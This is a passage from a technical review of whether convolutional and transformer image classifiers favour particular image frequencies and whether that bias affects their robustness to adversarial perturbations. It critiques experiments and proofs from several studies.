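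The experimental evidence is mixed. On artificial two-dimensional data, Sanyal and colleagues found that standard training produced much simpler decision boundaries than robustness required. Adversarial training produced more intricate boundaries that were more robust, and assigning each point to the class of its nearest training example was also more robust than standard training. They also trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and merged its answers into the broader categories. This network withstood attacks better than one trained directly on the broad categories. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports the opposite for adversarially trained networks, where more output classes made the final two-way decision less robust. The difference in training method may explain the conflict. Neither of the experiments on class count measured response frequency, and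 the number of classes is at best an indirect guide to it.

### Smoother activations in large models

Chang and colleagues tested robustness in the CLIP models they had modified to compute simpler functions. They trained the models further on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 on pixel changes. In the ResNet-50 version, replacing the ReLU with a smoother function raised accuracy on ordinary images from 96.0% to 96.7%. But it lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the gradient step many times, from 41.2% to 26.6%, and accuracy under the single-step attack from 53.9% to 49.3%.

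A vision transformer gave a similar result. Scaling up the weights of its normalisation layers, which Chang and colleagues treat as making the function more complex, raised its accuracy under the repeated attack from 21.7% to 32.5%. Accuracy showed no consistent trend under an attack that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients. A little smoothing raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 15.6% to 17.8%, but the strongest smoothing reduced it to 3.6%.

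These results are evidence against the idea that smoother components automatically make a network more robust. They are weaker evidence about response frequency itself, because robustness fell by a third in the ResNet-50 models with almost no change in overall smoothness, measured as the variation of the output along paths between whole images.

Part of the fall may also come from the attack becoming more effective. A smoother activation function can give the attacker more informative gradients, which help the same method find better perturbations. Chang and colleagues computed perturbations on the original ResNet-50 and on the most strongly smoothed version, then tested both sets on an unmodified ResNet-101. Those from the smoothed network were slightly more effective, lowering accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for those from the original.

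## Does Fourier sparsity survive in nonlinear networks with small filters?

Nonlinear networks seem to keep a preference for few image frequencies when their filters are as wide as the image. The preference is much weaker with the small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, that most practical networks use. The theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues covers neither case, and they left small filters as an open question.

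Most of the experimental evidence comes from Ortega Caro and colleagues. A revised version of their 2020 study appeared in a journal as Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels*. They hypothesise that convolution favours predictors with few frequencies, with or without nonlinear functions, and that small filters shift the energy of those predictors (their squared DFT amplitudes) towards high image frequencies. They also hypothesise that adversarial perturbations contain the frequencies that the network uses.

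### Four architectures on CIFAR-10

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained fully connected, locally connected, full-width convolutional and bounded-width convolutional networks. A locally connected network processes small patches of the image, as a bounded-width network does, but has separate weights for every position. Each kind had one or three hidden layers, with or without ReLUs. They calculated β exactly for the linear networks. A nonlinear network has no single β, so they used the gradient of its output with respect to the image, and this gradient varies from image to image. Their main attack was projected gradient descent with a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

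| Linear network | ‖β̂‖₁ | ‖β̂‖₁ / ‖β̂‖₂ | ‖δ̂‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 2232 | 4.1 | 506 |
| Full-width, one hidden layer | 1598 | 2.9 | 376 |
| Bounded-width, one hidden layer | 2623 | 5.2 | 556 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 2168 | 3.9 | 504 |
| Full-width, three hidden layers | 1418 | 2.7 | 265 |
| Bounded-width, three hidden layers | 2392 | 4.8 | 550 |

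The ratio in the third column does not depend on the length of β, and a lower ratio means a sparser spectrum. The full-width networks had the sparsest predictors, and depth made them sparser still, as the linear theory predicts. The bounded-width networks had the least sparse predictors. According to the caption, convolutional models have a smaller ‖β̂‖₁, but this is true only of the full-width ones. In nonlinear networks, the perturbations followed the same order, with ‖δ̂‖₁ at 405 for full-width, 534 for fully connected and 665 for bounded-width networks.

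The spectra of β and δ were only loosely related, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.35 for the linear networks. Ortega Caro and colleagues expected a closer match because δ should be proportional to β in a linear model. That holds for ℓ2 attacks, but the best pixel-ℓ∞ attack depends only on the signs of the weights. For example, the predictor x/15 for the four-pixel image uses all four frequencies. Its weights are all positive, so the best pixel-ℓ∞ attack darkens every pixel equally and contains only the flat pattern.

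The results for linear networks also support the theorem less directly than they seem to. The theorem assumes linearly separable data, but a linear classifier cannot separate the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. These networks classified about 40% of the test images correctly. Without separability, the usual classification losses have essentially one best β, which all these architectures can represent. If training had converged, the networks should have had the same ‖β̂‖₁. The differences therefore reflect where each network was when training stopped rather than the limit that the theorem describes.

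### The attacks succeeded on every architecture

Projected gradient descent succeeded 100% of the time on every fully connected, locally connected and convolutional network that Ortega Caro and colleagues tested, and at least 99.7% of the time on the vision transformers they also tested. Architecture changed the spectrum of the perturbations but had little effect on how often the attacks succeeded.

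The experiment cannot show which architectures are more robust because the attack success rate is at its ceiling for every network. Ranking them would require weaker attacks or a comparison of the smallest perturbation that fools each network. The 2020 abstract states that larger filters reduce the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The 2024 abstract omits this but still presents control over such biases as essential for robustness.

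### Signals hidden in the spectrum

To find out which frequencies a network readily learns, Ortega Caro and colleagues added an artificial signal to each image that identified its class. For each class, they drew random DFT coefficients, kept a random 20% or 10%, and added these to the spectrum of every training and test image in that class. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | No signal | Signal in 20% of coefficients | Signal in 10% |
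|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Fully connected, nonlinear | 48.5 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
| Full-width, linear | 41.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Full-width, nonlinear | 52.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 |
| Bounded-width, linear | 41.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| Bounded-width, nonlinear | 56.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |

Halving the number of coefficients in the signal helped the full-width networks and hurt the fully connected ones, with and without ReLUs. A preference for few frequencies would have this effect, so this is the study's best evidence that Fourier sparsity survives in nonlinear networks with full-width filters. The bounded-width networks did best, but something other than sparsity must explain why, because they did slightly worse with the sparser signal and the linear ones among them had the least sparse predictors.

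A second experiment confined the signal to a ring of low, medium or high image frequencies and used only linear networks. All of them learned the low-frequency signal almost perfectly. With three hidden layers, the results for the other two rings were:

| Linear network | Medium frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Locally connected | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Full-width | 39.8 | 41.0 |
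| Bounded-width | 94.2 | 98.5 |

The bounded-width network scored 42.5% without a signal. Adding one raised its score by 52 points in the medium ring and 56 in the high ring. The signal was 100 times weaker in the high ring because fine detail in photographs is faint, so small differences between the columns mean little. The network could evidently use a wide range of frequencies, but these results don't show that it preferred the highest.

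All four networks can represent the same linear predictors, so the bounded-width network's success shows that the others could also have scored about 98% and were still far from the end of training. Speed of learning may therefore explain part of the difference. Weights at high image frequencies converge late because photographs have little power there, so a network that trains faster will have more high-frequency weight when training stops. The full-width networks also had a lower maximum learning rate (0.002) than the fully connected and locally connected ones (0.01). Comparing spectra at equal training loss would help to separate the effect of speed from a lasting bias.

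Caro and colleagues kept only the ring experiment in the journal version. They cite it as evidence that the bias extends to nonlinear models, but their table covers only linear ones.

### What the uncertainty principle implies

Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the high frequencies by the Fourier uncertainty principle, which says that a vector cannot be concentrated on a few positions and a few frequencies at once. If S is a small set of positions and Ω a set of low frequencies, every filter w satisfies

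‖w outside S‖₂ + ‖ŵ outside Ω‖₂ ≥ C·‖w‖₂,

where the constant C depends only on S and Ω. A filter that is zero outside S must therefore have some of its energy outside the low frequencies. They conclude that smaller filters have more energy at high frequencies.

But the principle forces a spectrum to be spread out, not high. The one-pixel filter (1, 0, 0, 0) is as small as a filter can be, and its DFT is (½, ½, ½, ½), which is perfectly flat. If Ω is instead a set of high frequencies, the same inequality says that a small filter must have some energy outside the high frequencies. Two-pixel filters can lean either way:

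| Filter | DFT amplitudes |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 0.71, 0, 0.71 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71 |

Flipping the sign of every second weight in a filter swaps its low and high frequencies without changing its width, so filter width alone cannot explain a bias toward either end of the spectrum.

The last step of the proof, which extends the claim from one filter to a stack of them, also contains an error. Here κ is the length of the low-frequency part of a spectrum divided by its total length. The proof bounds κ for the combined filter by the product of the κs of the separate filters. This fails for two one-pixel filters with D = 2. Each filter is (1, 0), with DFT (0.71, 0.71), so each κ is 0.71. Multiplying the spectra gives (0.5, 0.5), whose length is 0.71, so the combined κ is 0.5/0.71 = 0.71, which exceeds the claimed bound of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5.

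The proof goes wrong by dividing the two sides of an inequality by different numbers. The low-frequency part of the product is at most as long as the product of the low-frequency parts, but the proof divides the first by the length of the combined spectrum, here 0.71, and the second by the product of the separate lengths, here 1. With ten such filters, the claimed bound falls to 0.03, while the true value is still 0.71.

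Even a correct version would not describe the whole network, because the proof defines β as the combination of the convolutional filters, without the final layer. That layer has a weight for every position, so it can cancel or amplify any frequency that the filters let through. For example, a linear network with one-pixel filters can still compute every linear predictor.

### What the filter-size experiments support

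The measurements remain valid even though the proof fails. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with filters from 3 by 3 to 32 by 32 pixels, and measured the share of β's energy outside a central frequency band of width 15. This share fell as filter size increased.

Spreading energy more evenly across frequencies could by itself produce this trend. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 DFT coefficients, and only 225 lie in the central 15 by 15 block, so a flat spectrum has 78% of its energy outside the block. If a predictor for photographs would otherwise concentrate on low frequencies, flattening its spectrum would raise the high-frequency share. This weaker explanation also fits the ring experiment, where the bounded-width network did well at both medium and high frequencies.

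Two findings are harder to explain by filter size. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters act together like a 7 by 7 filter, so the limit on concentration should loosen with depth, but the deeper networks had more high-frequency energy. Locally connected networks have equally small filters but had less high-frequency energy than bounded-width networks. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that the effect requires shared weights as well as small filters. This seems right, but the uncertainty principle does not explain why.

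### Exact results for small filters

The weight cost that Jagadeesan and colleagues calculated, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given β, shows what small filters change in a two-layer linear network. No DFT coefficient of a filter with K weights can exceed √(K/D) times the filter's length. A small filter therefore cannot put all its weight behind a single frequency, and the final layer needs larger weights to compensate. For predictors of length 1 on a 28 by 28 image, the costs are:

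| Filter | Flat pattern or checkerboard | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 3 by 3 | 18.7 | 56 |
| 28 by 28 | 2 | 56 |

The advantage of a single frequency over a single pixel shrinks from a factor of 28 with full-width filters to a factor of 3 with 3×3 filters. At every filter width, neither the lowest nor the highest frequency has an advantage over the other.

For filters of two pixels in a row, the exact cost is

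2√D · √( min over α of Σₘ |β̂ₘ|² / (1 + α·cos(2πm/D)) ), with α between −1 and 1.

A positive α lowers the penalty on low frequencies, and a negative α lowers it on high ones. The penalty for each β is calculated with the α that makes it smallest, so it favours predictors weighted towards either low or high frequencies, with no preference between the two. Lawrence and colleagues note that the penalty may have no closed formula for wider filters that are still short of full width.

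Yun and colleagues worked out what gradient flow learns from a single image with two-pixel filters, given a condition on the starting weights. If neighbouring pixels tend to have the same sign, the network learns a smoothed copy of the image. If they tend to have opposite signs, it learns a sharpened one. On the four-pixel image x = (3.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), where they agree, the predictors that give a score of 1 are:

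| Filter width | β | β̂ | ‖β̂‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.23, 0.03, 0.10, 0.03) | (0.20, 0.07, 0.13, 0.07) | 0.47 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15) | (0.30, 0.05, 0, 0.05) | 0.40 |
| 4 (full width) | (0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | (0.33, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 |

The two-pixel filter removes the highest frequency. On x′ = (3.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5), it removes the flat pattern instead and gives β̂ = (0, 0.05, 0.30, 0.05). Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so for a single photograph this result predicts a bias towards low image frequencies, the opposite of the hypothesis. With many images, the outcome depends on what distinguishes the classes.

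The Fourier-ℓ∞ radius rises from 2.14 to 2.5 to 3 as ‖β̂‖₁ falls. Small filters therefore give part of the protection that Faghri and colleagues derived for full-width filters.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also trained networks on small, separable sets of images, as the theory requires. On 128 MNIST images of 0s and 1s, their plots showed no Fourier sparsity in the linear predictors with 1 by 1 filters, some with 3 by 3 and a great deal with 28 by 28. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and dogs. This differs from Ortega Caro and colleagues' finding that small filters gave less sparse predictors than fully connected layers, and the separable data are a likely reason. Over the three filter widths, the weight cost fell from 10.3 to 4.5 to about 2.7 in the linear networks and from 11.4 to 5.2 to 3.5 in ReLU networks. This suggests that filter width matters in much the same way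 in ReLU networks, though the frequencies a nonlinear network uses cannot be determined from the weight cost alone.

### Few frequencies inside deep nonlinear networks

A newer theory covers deep ReLU networks, though still with full-width filters. Wen and Jacot (2024), in *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, assume that training penalises the squared weights, and ask how large the weights must be to represent a function f with L layers. For large L, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is roughly L times a number they call the rank of f. They conjecture that this rank is a count of image frequencies. The network's first layers map the image to a representation with only a few frequencies, the middle layers pass it along, and the last layers compute the output. Each frequency in the representation adds to the sum of squared weights in every middle layer, so the penalty strongly favours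 keeping few frequencies when the network is deep. Wen and Jacot prove that the rank is no larger than this count, and that the two are equal in some cases.

All frequencies carry the same penalty unless the network uses pooling, which blurs each layer's output by averaging nearby positions. With pooling, the penalty on a frequency is 1/m̃², where m̃ is the factor by which the pooling filter multiplies its amplitude. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbours using weights ¼, ½ and ¼ leaves the flat pattern unchanged and halves a wave that repeats every four pixels, so the wave's penalty is four times as large. Pooling therefore makes the architecture favour low image frequencies. These frequencies also belong to the network's internal representation, so the theory does not directly give the spectrum of its gradients or adversarial perturbations.

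### How much depends on the images?

On MNIST, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the perturbation spectra of their architectures. They attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. A 3 by 3 filter covers a similarly small part of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the null result is further evidence that small filters do not force a network to use high frequencies.

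The 2024 version compares five data sets by half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of the energy lies. Small filters raised this frequency on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers, but the results differed on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). The abstract nevertheless says the effect holds "independently of the training dataset".

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, put the images first. They showed that penalising the squared weights of a linear convolutional network with full-width filters is equivalent to adding

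λL · Σₘ |β̂ₘ|^(2/L)

to the loss, in the simplest case of one channel and one output. Here λ is the strength of the penalty. A frequency with little power in the images needs a large weight to affect the output, so the penalty suppresses it first. They predicted that networks become most sensitive to the frequencies that are common in their training images, and that depth and a stronger penalty tighten the match. Experiments with nonlinear convolutional networks confirmed these predictions on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 without its low frequencies, to check that sensitivity follows the data.

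Godfrey and colleagues set out to explain why convolutional networks are sensitive to low frequencies, which seems to contradict Ortega Caro and colleagues. Part of the conflict may come from how each group summarizes the spectrum. Godfrey and colleagues average the sensitivity over all coefficients at a given distance from zero frequency, while the half-power frequency used by Ortega Caro and colleagues depends on total energy. More coefficients lie at larger distances, so a spectrum can have its largest amplitudes at low frequencies and most of its energy at high ones.

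### Vision transformers

Vision transformers contain little convolution. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained three on CIFAR-10, with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, to about 80% accuracy. They compared these with ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network that they stopped training at a similar accuracy. The adversarial perturbations for all three transformers had more energy at low image frequencies than those for ResNet18, and larger patches lowered the frequencies further.

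The first layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so it amounts to a convolution that moves one whole patch at a time. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies again. This is the study's best-controlled test of weight sharing, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

Caro and colleagues found a similar order among pretrained ImageNet models. Convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequencies, followed by convolution-transformer hybrids and then transformers. Such models can differ in more than their use of convolution, including in how they were trained.

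### Later uses of the finding

Later studies have cited the high-frequency bias more than they have retested it. *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs* (2023) starts from this bias to study how filter size affects accuracy across gender and race. *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks* justifies using only one attack by citing the original study's separate finding that several attacks produce similar spectra.

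Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, tested the third step of the hypothesis. One of them, Anselmi, also worked on the original study. For each CIFAR-10 image, they trained a filter to remove as many frequencies as possible while a small ResNet still classified the image correctly. They trained a second filter to do the same for the attacked image while preserving the wrong answer. The two sets of filters were clearly related, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 on a nonlinear measure and 0.25 to 0.30 on a linear one for two of the attacks. This supports a link between the frequencies a network needs and those an attack exploits, but the study did not test the effect of filter width.

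### Perturbations during training

Ortega Caro and colleagues also attacked ResNet18 at successive points during its training on CIFAR-10. The perturbations were large and contained mostly low image frequencies early in training, then became smaller and contained higher frequencies. The researchers present this change as a reflection of the frequency principle.

The frequency principle concerns response frequency, but they measured the image frequency of δ. The same drift can occur in a linear model, whose response frequency is zero throughout. Suppose that the best predictor gives equal weight to two image frequencies, and that the images have amplitude 5 at the lower one and 1 at the higher one. If each step of linear regression removes 10% of the error at the lower frequency, it removes only 0.4% at the higher one, which has a twenty-fifth of the power. The best ℓ2 attack then changes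 as follows:

| Training steps | Weights, low and high | High-frequency share of the attack's energy | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65, 0.04 | 0.4% | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.00, 0.98 | 49% | 4.27 |

The perturbation moves to a higher image frequency and shrinks, as it did for ResNet18. Godfrey and colleagues discuss a general form of this effect, principal component bias, in which deep linear networks first learn the directions along which the data vary most. ResNet18's perturbations could also have shrunk because the network fitted unusual or mislabelled images late in training.

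Repeating the experiment with the sign of alternate pixels flipped in a checkerboard pattern could separate the explanations. The flip exchanges low and high image frequencies but preserves every distance between images, so the response frequencies of the labels stay the same. In a fully connected network, any drift from low to high image frequencies would certainly become a drift from high to low, for the same reason as with shuffled pixels. In a convolutional network such as ResNet18, the experiment would show how much of the drift comes from the images and how much from the architecture.

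## Does relying on low image frequencies make a classifier robust?

Relying on low image frequencies sometimes makes a classifier more robust, but usually not by much. The argument that it should help is that convolutional networks rely on fine detail, which small perturbations easily disturb, so a network that relied on coarse structure would be hard to fool.

This argument leaves out how far apart the classes are along each wave. Suppose a linear classifier uses a single wave, scaled to unit length, and the two classes differ by d in their component along it. The best boundary lies halfway between them, so the ℓ2 radius is d/2, whatever the wave's frequency. In photographs, a wave with 2 cycles across the picture has about five times the amplitude of one with 10 cycles, and if d differs by the same factor, so does the radius. On data whose classes differ mainly in texture, a high-frequency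 wave could give the larger radius.

Restricting a linear classifier to low frequencies also cannot increase the largest radius achievable on its training images, because low-frequency predictors are a subset of all linear predictors. The restriction helps only if training would otherwise end far from the best predictor.

### Where the idea came from

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why training CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images or adversarial examples made them more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones. The table gives percentage accuracy for each corruption, averaged over five severities.

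| Training | Ordinary images | Shot noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96 | 68 | 90 | 82 |
| With Gaussian noise | 94 | 92 | 72 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 83 | 73 | 77 |

Noise has much more high-frequency content than a photograph, whereas fog and low contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore added waves of different frequencies to the test images, one at a time and all with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest.

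Adversarial training thus made networks both more robust and more dependent on low frequencies, but two of the paper's results are evidence against the second change causing the first. Training on noise with the same average spectrum as fog made a network more resistant to low-frequency waves, yet its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Also, the adversarial perturbations for the standard network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they had a larger share of fine detail than a photograph but included low frequencies too. Yin and colleagues concluded that removing fine detail, for example by JPEG compression, should not stop an attacker, who can search the low frequencies instead.

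Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a more direct case against relying on fine detail. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into coarse and fine parts. For some pictures, a ResNet18 classified the fine part correctly, although people could barely see anything in it, and misclassified the coarse part, which looked almost like the original. A network that changes its answer when the fine part is removed cannot be robust to perturbations as large as that part, but that part may be far larger than a typical adversarial perturbation.

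Adversarially trained networks tend to have smooth filters in their first layer, so Wang and colleagues also tried smoothing the filters of an already trained network by adding neighbouring weights to each weight. Under projected gradient descent with a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, the strongest smoothing raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86% to 63%. An adversarially trained network reached 40% under the same attack, and smoothing its filters reduced this to 34%. The test was crude because the later layers were not retrained to suit the smoothed filters, but smooth filters alone were clearly not enough to reproduce the robustness that adversarial training gives.

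Wang and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite for the low-to-high rule, found that their network learned coarse structure first, but they attributed this to the data. With the tightest cut-off, a network trained only on the coarse parts of images classified 62% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 20% for one trained on the remainder. When they shuffled the labels, which removes any link between coarse structure and class, the network no longer learned coarse structure first.

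### The data set matters

Most of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the measurements on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it. They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the DFT, to measure how strongly each frequency of a perturbation affected the network's output. On CIFAR-10, the strongest effects were towards high frequencies after standard training and shifted lower after adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the strongest effects were at low and middle frequencies even after standard training. The pattern held for a second architecture, for ℓ2 attacks and for shrunken ImageNet pictures.

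Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images missing 90% of the lowest quarter of their frequencies. This reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network evidently relied most on low frequencies, which an attacker could exploit. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes earlier findings on low- and high-frequency attacks as contradictory. Differences between data sets explain at least part of the contradiction.

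Training also affects which frequencies a classifier is vulnerable to. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped frequency bands between CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions. The middle and high bands of the adversarial versions caused most of the loss in accuracy for standard networks, while the low and middle bands caused most of it for adversarially trained ones. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) took the DFT of the gradient with respect to the image and found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the data set, training method and architecture.

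Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, went beyond measurement and pushed networks towards low frequencies. They added a penalty to the loss,

λ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖²,

where x_low is the image without its high frequencies and f gives the network's class scores. The penalty is small when removing fine detail leaves the scores unchanged. The table shows the best accuracy they reached under projected gradient descent with a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, first with this penalty and then with a second penalty that also ties the scores to those of the high-frequency part.

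| Data set | Low-frequency penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Ten broad ImageNet classes | 0% | 36% |

On SVHN, where most of the information about the class lies at low frequencies, the low-frequency penalty improved robustness, but only with some cut-offs. On the other two data sets, where the information is spread more widely across frequencies, it gave no robustness. Bernhard and colleagues used a different architecture for each data set, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

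The zeros may arise because the penalty makes the network ignore only the kind of fine detail found in training images. An attacker can add fine detail of another kind, and a nonlinear network may still respond to it. On CIFAR-10, a high-frequency penalty that did not help by itself raised accuracy under attack from 55% to 60% when combined with adversarial training, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

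### Correlations across ImageNet models

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ImageNet models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in training. They measured each model's low-frequency bias as the share of its accuracy that it kept on images without fine detail. Models with more low-frequency bias tended to be more accurate under a weak attack (a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 0.5/255). Models with more high-frequency bias tended to be less accurate under attack but to do better on every other kind of test, including corrupted images and sketches.

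Within the adversarially trained group, however, accuracy under attack rose with low-frequency bias up to a point and then fell. Part of that decline probably occurs because accuracy under attack depends both on how many ordinary images a model classifies correctly and on how many of those correct answers survive the attack. Among the models trained against ℓ2 attacks, the one with the highest accuracy under attack classified 70% of ordinary images and 64% of attacked images correctly. The model trained against the strongest ℓ2 attacks lost fewer correct answers under attack but started with fewer, scoring 56% on ordinary images and 54% on attacked ones.

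Models with almost no high-frequency bias ranged from very fragile to very robust, so Gavrikov and Keuper rejected the idea that this bias explains robustness. The top performers were all adversarially trained, which by itself could produce the overall correlation between the bias and robustness. A study of finished models also cannot separate the effect of a frequency preference from the other effects of the training that produced it.

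Basile and colleagues studied which frequencies attacks exploit in individual images. The frequencies a network needs correlated with those an attack needs, and this also held for larger images from ten ImageNet classes. On their nonlinear measure, the correlation there was 0.62 to 0.63 for a ResNet-18 and 0.56 to 0.59 for a vision transformer. Both sets of frequencies come from the same image, so the image's own spectrum may explain some of the correlation. Still, if attacks follow the frequencies a network needs, making the network rely on lower frequencies may only shift attacks to those frequencies.

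Basile and colleagues also trained one frequency filter per class to undo attacks. On CIFAR-10, the filters raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks from 0% to 54% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92% to 74%. However, these attacks targeted the network without its filters, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew the filters might defeat the whole system.

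### Networks guided by brain data

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. Earlier researchers had trained image classifiers both to name objects and to match human brain activity. The activity came from seven regions of the ventral visual stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Networks guided by regions further along the pathway withstood attacks better. One proposed explanation was that brain data steer networks towards low image frequencies. Another was that they steer networks towards the "human channel", a band of middle frequencies that people depend on to recognise objects.

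Shao and colleagues first tested whether robustness was correlated with frequency. They compared seven guided networks with four controls: an unguided baseline, one guided by random noise, and two guided by brain responses to the wrong pictures. They attacked each network with a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, kept the perturbations that succeeded, and calculated how much of their power was in each frequency band. Then they correlated each band's change from the baseline with the gain in robustness.

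| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Other attack sizes, an ℓ2 attack and a single-step attack gave similar spectra. The correlation of 0.98 comes from ten networks, most of which differ by their position along one pathway in the brain. Anything that changes steadily along that pathway would correlate with robustness, so the correlation alone does not explain why some networks are more robust. The bands are also not independent, because their shares of power add up to 100%. The correlation for 7 to 14 cycles has a p-value of 0.033, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six bands.

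### Training towards the same bands

Shao and colleagues then imposed the frequency preferences without brain data. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes and replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with phase-scrambled versions. Scrambling keeps each wave's amplitude but shifts its position at random, so the waves no longer line up into edges and shapes. They left the phases in one frequency band intact, which made that band the only useful one in the altered pictures.

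They trained five networks for each condition, attacked them with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255, and summarised accuracy across all limits as a single number.

| Phases left intact | Robustness compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower |
| Low frequencies, in three versions | Equal or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
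| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

Preference for the human channel correlated almost perfectly with robustness, but training networks to have this preference made them easier to fool, and a stronger preference made them even easier to fool. The perturbation spectra confirmed that the training had shifted reliance towards the intended band. The paper gives the centre of the human-channel mask as 4.5 octaves, which is about 23 cycles per image if the scale is the same as elsewhere in the paper. That is below the channel, but the measured shift was in the channel, so the discrepancy may only be a difference in units.

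Two of the low-frequency versions also kept part of the human channel, as earlier blurring experiments had done. If the channel had caused the gains in those experiments, training on the channel alone should have produced larger gains.

The comparison that showed small gains from low frequencies was not entirely fair, because the guided networks had started from pretrained weights. Shao and colleagues therefore trained more low-frequency networks with a matching recipe. These networks shifted towards low frequencies about two to four times as much as the guided networks did. The one that favoured frequencies below 3.5 cycles still did not outperform any of the seven guided networks. One trained with a mixture of low-frequency masks did better, but only equalled the network guided by region LO, which had barely shifted towards low frequencies. If reliance on low frequencies were the main cause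 of the robustness, larger shifts should have brought larger gains.

Ordinary filtering, which removes the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them, did not improve robustness and shifted the network's reliance on frequencies less precisely than scrambling did. Filtered images don't train the network to ignore the removed frequencies when they appear in other images.

Shao and colleagues also compared which pairs of 1,000 pictures the networks and the brain treated as similar. Most of the frequency-trained networks were no closer to the brain than the baseline. Shao and colleagues suggest that guidance instead makes the categories more compact and easier to separate, and that the frequency shift is a by-product. That would fit the linear formula for the robust radius, in which a larger margin increases the radius at any frequency, but they did not test this explanation in this study.

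The scrambling intervention is limited because it changes more than a network's frequency preference, and any loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures also lowers accuracy under attack. Reliance on low frequencies might improve robustness more if the architecture imposed it. Shao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a fixed blurring layer improved robustness, though such a layer also changes the gradients the attacker uses.

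### Image frequency is a third question

These experiments can show which image frequencies a network uses, which ones an attack exploits, and whether changing the frequencies the network uses changes how well the attack works. Neither the sparsity theorem nor spectral bias predicts any of this.

The theorem counts non-zero DFT coefficients in linear networks, whereas these experiments add up power over wide frequency bands in nonlinear ones. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the human channel contains about 7,400 DFT coefficients. A network could rely on one of them or on all of them, and the band's total could be the same. Shifting a predictor's reliance from high frequencies to low ones therefore need not make it sparser.

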